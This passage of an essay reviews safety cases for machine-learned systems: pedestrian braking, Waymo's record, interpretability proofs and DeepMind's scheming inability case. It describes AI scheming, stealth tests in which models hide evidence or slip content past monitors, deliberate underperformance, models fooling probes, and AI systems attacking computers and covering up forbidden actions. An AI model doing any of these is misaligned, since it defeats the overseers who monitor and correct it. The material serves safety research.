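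When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes every check.

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Each of its six stages produces one part of the safety argument, and together the stages require 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

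The team limited SMIRK to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They then identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, and the driver could not prevent that.

**Requirements.** The team turned these hazards into numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The limits come largely from earlier research and a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of how many collisions would be tolerable. The team also left "pedestrian" undefined in these limits, so its meaning has to come from the data.

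Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, this meant images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. The simulator had eight human figures, and the team placed each in 616 scenes. They used three figures for training and two for their own tests, and kept the other three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final test. Five geometric shapes represented everything on the road other than pedestrians.

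The team trained YOLOv5s, a standard image detector with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the team chose the cut-off that kept false detections on the development data within the limit.

To verify the network, engineers who had not helped develop it tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had held back. This guards against the problem with evolved programs, where a search can select a program that does well only on the test used to select it.

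**Deployment.** The team then ran the whole system, SMIRK, in 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. It braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never for a shape. The car still hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away.

The final image test gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
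|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentage in the first row understates the detector's performance because it is a share of all images, including the roughly 4% without a pedestrian. The last row has a more serious problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, but Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3%. The complete system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

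### The check for unfamiliar images

The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the requirements allowed, so SMIRK needs its second network, an autoencoder. It compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

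The check rejected all the shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. The construction worker accounted for about 92% of the additional misses, perhaps because his clothes looked least like those in the training data. He appeared in roughly a third of the nearby images, so SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of the nearby images that showed him. That is over the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well under it. Borg and colleagues examined the child separately, as the hardest case for the detector, and found that those results met the limits.

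Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. It still braked for the worker every time in the system tests. But the check makes ghost braking rarer and missed pedestrians more common, especially pedestrians who look unlike the training examples. The team accepted this because a driver is there to brake. A driverless car would need a different response to an unfamiliar image.

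### What the SMIRK case leaves open

Borg and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. Almost nothing varies in the simulated scenes apart from moving clouds, and the scenes contain only what somebody puts there, so the network had very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes had a different, simpler one. The case excludes deliberate attacks and people sitting or lying on the road. The team has not systematically analysed how much of the argument would apply to a real car.

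The test set also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Its images come from video of only three human figures, so thousands of them are nearly identical. A network that performed poorly on one kind of clothing could fail on many images at once, as the check did with the worker.

In the TCAS II specification, a reader can trace a reason down to a particular rule. SMIRK's argument instead follows the stages of its development and does not explain how the network recognises a person. The claims about the network's behaviour rest on tests because Borg and colleagues considered formal methods too immature for a network this complex. A reviewer can still use their documents to find a missing type of pedestrian or a changed limit.

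### Two views of learned components

SMIRK's case mostly follows what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness view, which seeks assurance of the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They prefer what they call the dependability view, which relies on simpler guards around the component. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes. Engineers already treated bought-in software of unknown quality in a similar way.

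A guard is a simpler component that monitors a less trusted one while it runs and overrides it when a limit is crossed. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a neural network flies a drone inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone gets too close to the edge.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second, and the fallback can brake it at 4 metres per second squared and then hold it in a hover. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. The drone may cover another 10 metres in the half second the guard can take to react, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. A guard set to trigger at a measured distance of 65 metres from the edge will therefore keep the drone inside.

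This argument depends on the brakes, the reaction time and the position sensor, all of which engineers can assess by ordinary methods. Developers can retrain the network without revising the argument, because no part of it relies on the network, as long as the drone's top speed stays the same. The fallback must itself be safe, though, and hovering would not help a drone with an empty battery.

### When the guard also has to see

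A car's guard can be a conventional program that checks whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it relies on a map of nearby objects that usually comes from learned perception. If the perception system leaves a pedestrian off the map, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that would hit that pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the perception failure that led an Uber self-driving car to kill a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" or "unknown", and never established a path for her. A guard using the same information would also have had no path to check.

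One solution is a guard that needs only simple sensing. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests radar-based emergency braking, with a claim limited to something like forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Engineers could give strong assurance for that claim, but it leaves out many other kinds of crash. The guard may also brake hard when a small change of speed would have been enough, or cause a rear-end collision.

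They therefore suggest adding a learned safety system between the main system and the emergency brake. If the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would detect only an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The middle system could have detected an unidentified obstacle earlier and moved the car to another lane. Nobody has to prove that the middle system is safe, because it is only meant to make emergency braking rarer.

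The benefit of a second perception system depends on whether its failures are independent of the first system's. If each system fails once in 10,000 situations and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million. But fog or an unusual posture may confuse both. If the second system fails in 1% of the situations where the first does, they fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that such failures are independent.

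Their own view therefore depends partly on the other. A strictly guarded car could respond only to hazards that simple sensors can detect, while a more capable car has to rely partly on learned perception, which nobody can yet assure to a high standard. Changing the task can avoid this choice. For instance, a shuttle bus on its own closed track has much less to recognise.

### Standards for learned components

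Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards that malfunctions cause. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities are inadequate, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor whether the claims in their safety case hold in service. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will make automatic emergency braking standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In aviation, the industry guideline ASTM F3269-17 endorses guards for unmanned aircraft. Borg and colleagues mention work by the European Union's aviation safety agency to extend conventional standards to machine learning. Borg and colleagues also point out that standards such as ISO 21448 leave each organisation to decide how to collect its evidence and to argue that it is sufficient.

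### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has gathered far more evidence on the road than SMIRK's developers could produce in a simulator. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

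The analysis on Waymo's safety page covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo counts all crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways.

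| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The injury benchmark is corrected for underreporting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.7 and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

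The published reduction implies about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 50. Even with so few crashes, chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 82–99% if the benchmark is right.

Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

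This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than ordinary drivers would have on the same streets. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how the cars compare with a careful driver. Waymo also says it lacks the data to adjust fully for time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

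### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, but deaths alone are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes among US human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes in 270 million miles.

Under the flat prior used earlier for failure-free testing, it takes 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below 1.25 per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash it takes about 380 million miles, and with two about 500 million. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so a single fatal crash caused by a speeding driver hitting one of its cars could add more than 100 million miles to the requirement.

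These figures are rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Still, 270 million miles is at best barely enough to show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider one death per billion miles a reasonable target at first sight. Showing that the cars meet it would take three billion miles without a death, and they think the public may demand a rate ten or a hundred times lower.

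The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a fault that kills people only in rare circumstances could leave the injury figures almost unchanged.

### Recalls

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, but Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but that the violations continued. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the software installation.

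Construction zones caused similar trouble. Waymo recalled cars in June after some drove past ramp closures, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls…* reports that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and that the state called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

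These incidents are compatible with the low injury rate. Passing a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, but it can kill a child. The crash comparison also does not cover freeways. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking smaller failures like these as safety performance indicators. If the safety case claims that the car stops for school buses, each violation is evidence against that claim, even if nobody is hurt.

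### After the software changes

The calculations above assume a constant crash rate, but Waymo changed its software while building up its mileage, and it is also adding a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. A retrained network may behave differently even if its training hardly changed, as the sorting networks did. The old miles are then stronger evidence for the company's development process than for the new version. They support the new version only to the extent that someone can show it is no worse than the old one.

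A large fleet can collect new evidence quickly. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles from April through June 2026. At the human rate, they would have had about eleven crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with fewer than one at Waymo's earlier rate. Three months would therefore be enough to detect a new version that was no safer than human drivers at avoiding such crashes, although people would be hurt in the process. The same mileage would produce fewer than one fatal crash at the human rate, so it would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

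Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its software is ready. A new version has no crash record yet, so the first people to share the road with it depend on that decision.

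## Small transformers: recovering an argument from a trained network

The evidence for SMIRK and for Waymo's cars does not rely on how their trained networks work internally. Flint advised working out the sorting network's method from the numbers inside it, a kind of reverse engineering that researchers call mechanistic interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some very small transformers did their task, then used that explanation to prove how accurate the networks were.

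Each transformer reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters, fewer than a single one of the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex analysed. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

### How the networks find the largest number

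An attention head gives each item in the input a weight and combines information from the items in those proportions. In these networks, an item's weight depends almost entirely on the number's size, and increasing the number by 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number normally gets the highest score.

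For the list 50, 49, 12, 3, the average figures that Gross and colleagues report give 50 about 77% of the weight and 49 nearly all the rest. A number copied with full weight scores about 22 points more than the others, so 50 scores about 12 points higher than 49. The direct path that bypasses the head typically changes a score by only 2 or 3 points. The order of the list matters even less. When the researchers removed its effect on the weights, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

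This explanation has gaps. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although that should matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 1 list in 7,000. The explanation is also weak when the largest number is only slightly larger than the others. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number gets only 53% of the weight, so its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points and the direct path could reverse it. A proof has to bound every leftover effect of this kind.

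### Long proofs and short ones

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number from a network's parameters, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. A mistaken explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

The brute-force proof requires no explanation of how the network works. The program runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because those were the longest they could check this way. There would be about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers.

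The second proof uses the fact that attention adds up contributions from each position. Suppose the list is 50, 12, 3, 20. The network gives its answer at the position of the last number, so the proof keeps 20 there and replaces the list with two simpler ones, 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 3, 3, 20. Apart from the effects of order and a positive scaling factor, 50's lead over any wrong answer on the original list is the average of its leads on the two simpler lists. If the network is right on both, it must be right on the original.

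The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a smaller third one. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

Their shortest proofs don't check even these combinations. They rely on the finding that a number five below the largest gets only about a five-hundredth of the largest number's weight. The program can therefore group all such small numbers and assume that the most harmful one is present. It also treats parts of the calculation that vary together as if they were independent, which can lose most of the guarantee.

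An example with invented numbers shows how bounding each part of a score separately weakens the guarantee, and how to reduce that loss. Suppose the score is f + g, and both parts depend on y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. When y is 2, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. The score is always at least 9, but a program that finds the lowest value of each part separately and adds them gets 0 + (−1), so it can guarantee only −1. If it first moves the average of g for each y into f, then f becomes 10 in both cases and the remainder of g is never below −1, so it can guarantee 9.

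The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Short | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Short, without moving averages between parts | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Short, with a simplified direct path and a careful limit on the error | 63.3% | 2 million |
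| Short, with a simplified direct path and a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The cubic proof is a good tradeoff, since it takes about four million times less work than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The short proof reduces the work by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. The short proof's advantage would grow on larger problems, because doubling the range of numbers multiplies the work by about 32 for brute force, 8 for the cubic proof and 4 for the short one.

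Proofs of the same length also tended to guarantee more when the explanation fitted the network better, that is, when the network's attention weights came closer to depending on size alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A good explanation should give a high guarantee from a short calculation.

Even the brute-force figure of 99.92% is not enough for someone who needs every answer to be right, because it leaves about 13,000 lists wrong. The task was also unusually well suited to the method, since everybody agrees on what "the largest number" means.

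### Small errors in the worst case

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle. Simplifying part of a network left a small remainder that looked like noise and did little harm when the network ran. The researchers could not explain why it did little harm, so they had to assume in the proof that the noise always fell in the most damaging way.

Suppose that 100 unexplained effects each change a score by 0.1, up or down. If their signs are independent, the total is usually around 1, but the worst case is 10, enough to reverse a lead of 5. This gap grows when one noisy step feeds into another. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, and the worst-case error for the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The proofs about ACAS X had a similar difficulty when they allowed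 for a slow pilot's worst possible behaviour.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle, because there would be nothing more to understand. Their networks also lacked the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks that make up much of an ordinary language model.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how one could, in principle, build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity at every layer as a combination of simpler features. But a crosscoder lists features without explaining how they produce one another, and the paper predicts that the resulting guarantee would be vacuous, meaning too low to be informative.

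### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to replace worst-case proofs with heuristic explanations. These rest on the assumption that effects are unrelated unless somebody has found a connection, and they give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

For the 100 effects above, a heuristic estimate would assume independent signs and put the chance of a total of 5 or more at about 1 in 3.5 million. If somebody then discovers that the effects come in ten groups of ten, and that the signs within each group always agree, the estimate rises to about 1 in 18. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong until somebody notices such a connection, so it belongs in a safety case as evidence, with a missed connection as an obvious defeater.

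ARC is interested in such estimates because testing is poor at finding rare behaviour, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out. The paper also expresses the hope that these estimates will work for networks that have no compact explanation a person could understand.

The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* is a large departure from Flint's helpful stories, because the explanation might be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. A reviewer could not follow the argument step by step, and would have to trust the algorithm based on its mathematics and its track record.

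In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete target, according to *ARC progress update*, which is to estimate a network's outputs better than random sampling can. There are early results:

- Jacob Hilton of ARC reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.
- The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to calculate a network's average output without running it once. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling. But the networks are untrained, with random parameters, and ARC calls the result part of the "base case" for a method that would follow a network through training.

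The structure that matters for safety comes from training, and the Alignment Research Center has few complete explanations of even tiny trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a complete explanation.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further difficulty about deceptive models. The explanation has to be found, presumably by another search, and that search would have to account for a model's scheming even though scheming doesn't improve its measured performance. It would also have to avoid wasting effort on everything else that doesn't improve performance. Someone at ARC replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

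### Reading large models neuron by neuron

Most interpretability research on large models aims to describe their parts, a weaker result than a proof or a numerical estimate. For years the obvious parts to describe, the neurons in the MLP blocks, seemed hopeless to interpret because many appeared polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to separate the concepts, and studied those instead.

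Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more parts than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

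On this view, a neuron that looks like a jumble is often one whose job grew during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the figures preliminary, since they depend on what counts as a single job. A project that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a different standard may all have contributed to the change.

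Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

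*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested the descriptions. AI agents studied neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the Qwen model's specialised blocks, its prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%.

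Most neurons may therefore have something like Flint's helpful story, but a safety argument still faces two difficulties. The first is the number of stories. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Within each family of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text (roughly a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. No person could read an argument with that many parts, though a program might.

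The other difficulty is that the tests average over ordinary text. A 2.9% rise in error there is little evidence of what happens in the rare situation where the discarded activity decides whether a model does something dangerous. The leftover noise in the small transformers raised the same problem on a much smaller scale. A safety claim would also usually need to establish that a neuron will never fire in a certain setting, which is harder than predicting when it fires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that researchers have no settled meaning for "understanding" and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

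### Monitoring instead of a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to explain fully how its models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and more urgent problems have come up. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

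*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

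The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the sentences to be true. Flint had warned about explanations that persuade without being accurate. The Anthropic researchers therefore checked their findings by independent methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

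Neurons have similar uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A finding like this can defeat a claim in a safety case, but failing to find a problem only weakly supports the claim, because the tool may have missed it.

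### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where.

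One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from a county in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. A reader can see that the rules treat young men and young women differently, and can object to that.

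A computer found these rules by searching only among short lists of rules, so the result was bound to be readable. This works well when each input already means something, as age and previous offences do, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, but a trained network still does the comparing. Mike Wu's tree-regularised networks, which *Search versus design* also discusses, are a compromise in which training penalises networks that only a large decision tree can imitate.

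Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model, then choose which lessons it learns. For example, a model trained on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang would ordinarily learn both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer could keep the arithmetic and drop the slang.

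Deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the model learns to produce the slang another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, and its main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. It rewarded a model for hallucinating less, as measured by a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. Models trained against a probe often learn to fool it, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, where training could not alter the activity the probe read. Hallucinations fell, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

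That is encouraging evidence about one behaviour, from a company whose business is interpretability, but it does not yet show that training can produce a network with a legible structure. Goodfire says its techniques mostly handle fairly simple behaviours and small circuits, and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift as training continues. If developers train a model to score well on an interpretability tool, a good score from that tool becomes weaker evidence, as with any test used to guide a search. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, which helps only if the two sets do not miss the same problems.

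### Explaining afterwards

Flint thinks it is much quicker to build a thing together with its explanation than to build something unwieldy and explain it later. Work on small transformers supports this. A programmer would find the largest of four numbers with a loop that remembers the largest so far, and the invariant "this is the largest of the first i numbers" proves the loop correct for lists of any length. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving how accurately small transformers do the same task. Apart from brute force, the best strategy guaranteed about 95% accuracy, and only for lists of four.

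The comparison is lopsided, as Flint concedes about sorting, because people train networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as detecting pedestrians. For such tasks, analyzing the trained network may be the only way to get an explanation.

Flint may also have been too pessimistic in expecting trained networks to be unwieldy. All 151 transformers learned much the same method, which can be described, and the neurons of large models now look more orderly than researchers believed in 2020. AI agents can also write the descriptions, so the labour of writing them matters less than it did.

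Even with more labour, Gross and colleagues would have had to accept each network's small errors as training had left them, whereas the seL4 team could change the kernel's design when a proof became awkward. Developers could instead make ease of proof part of the training objective, as some already do when they train image classifiers for provable local robustness.

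## Large language models: safety cases made from tests

Nobody can yet explain a large language model as fully as Gross and colleagues explained their small transformers, so a company making a safety case for one has to rely mainly on tests. No set of tests covers everything people will ask the model to do, especially when it works as an agent that writes and runs programs by itself. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to get round this problem by basing their safety argument on what their model could not do.

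### An argument from inability

An inability argument is a safety case which claims that a model cannot cause a harm because it lacks a necessary capability. For example, if an inspector measures a crane's motor and finds it too weak to lift a car, the inspector can rule out the crane dropping one without knowing the operator's intentions. Such arguments are attractive for AI because nobody can reliably establish what aims a model has.

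Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) made such an argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They wanted to rule out severe harm from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. Their argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are using it, and being able to exploit that knowledge.
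- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

The researchers supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In some of the stealth tests, a model had to hide evidence of what it had done or get forbidden content past an automated monitor. The models did not do well enough to cause concern about either ability.

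This premise fails only if the tests are wrong about both abilities. It therefore seems robust as long as the errors in the two sets of tests are independent, the same condition that applies to two perception systems in one car. A model that deliberately did badly would break that condition by making both sets of results unreliable.

The first premise needs a different kind of support because it concerns what severe harm requires, not what Gemini can do. For situational awareness, the researchers cited expert opinion. For stealth, they compared the model with an employee. They argued that companies' ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

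That comparison makes the safety case depend on people as well as on the model. The case is partly a control argument, which claims that safeguards would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report an outside review of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method with explicit side-conditions and defeaters, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

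The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for stating its argument more openly than most developers do. But they could not find a definition of "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper had said that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers objected that the company has to say what its safety case covers until society agrees on a definition. They adopted their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

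The main claim was also broader than the argument for it, which covered only scheming. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". But a misaligned model might cause harm openly, or a person might misuse it.

DeepMind also did not specify the system its claim was about. A company that deploys a language model usually gives it instructions, tools and a memory, and adds monitors and human reviewers. The safety case's reviewers wrote their own description of the system, which had eleven components. DeepMind's tests examined only one of them, the model itself. This matters for the first premise because the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model needs much less situational awareness to do damage if its instructions describe the company's computer network and its tools have broad permissions.

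The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. The model's published documentation cited the case, but a later DeepMind framework called this line of work exploratory.

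The review is unfairly harsh if the paper was meant as a research sketch, because the reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their complaints are also about departures from Bloomfield's own notation, which DeepMind had never agreed to follow. The missing definitions are a more serious problem, because without them no method could establish whether the claim was true.

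### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

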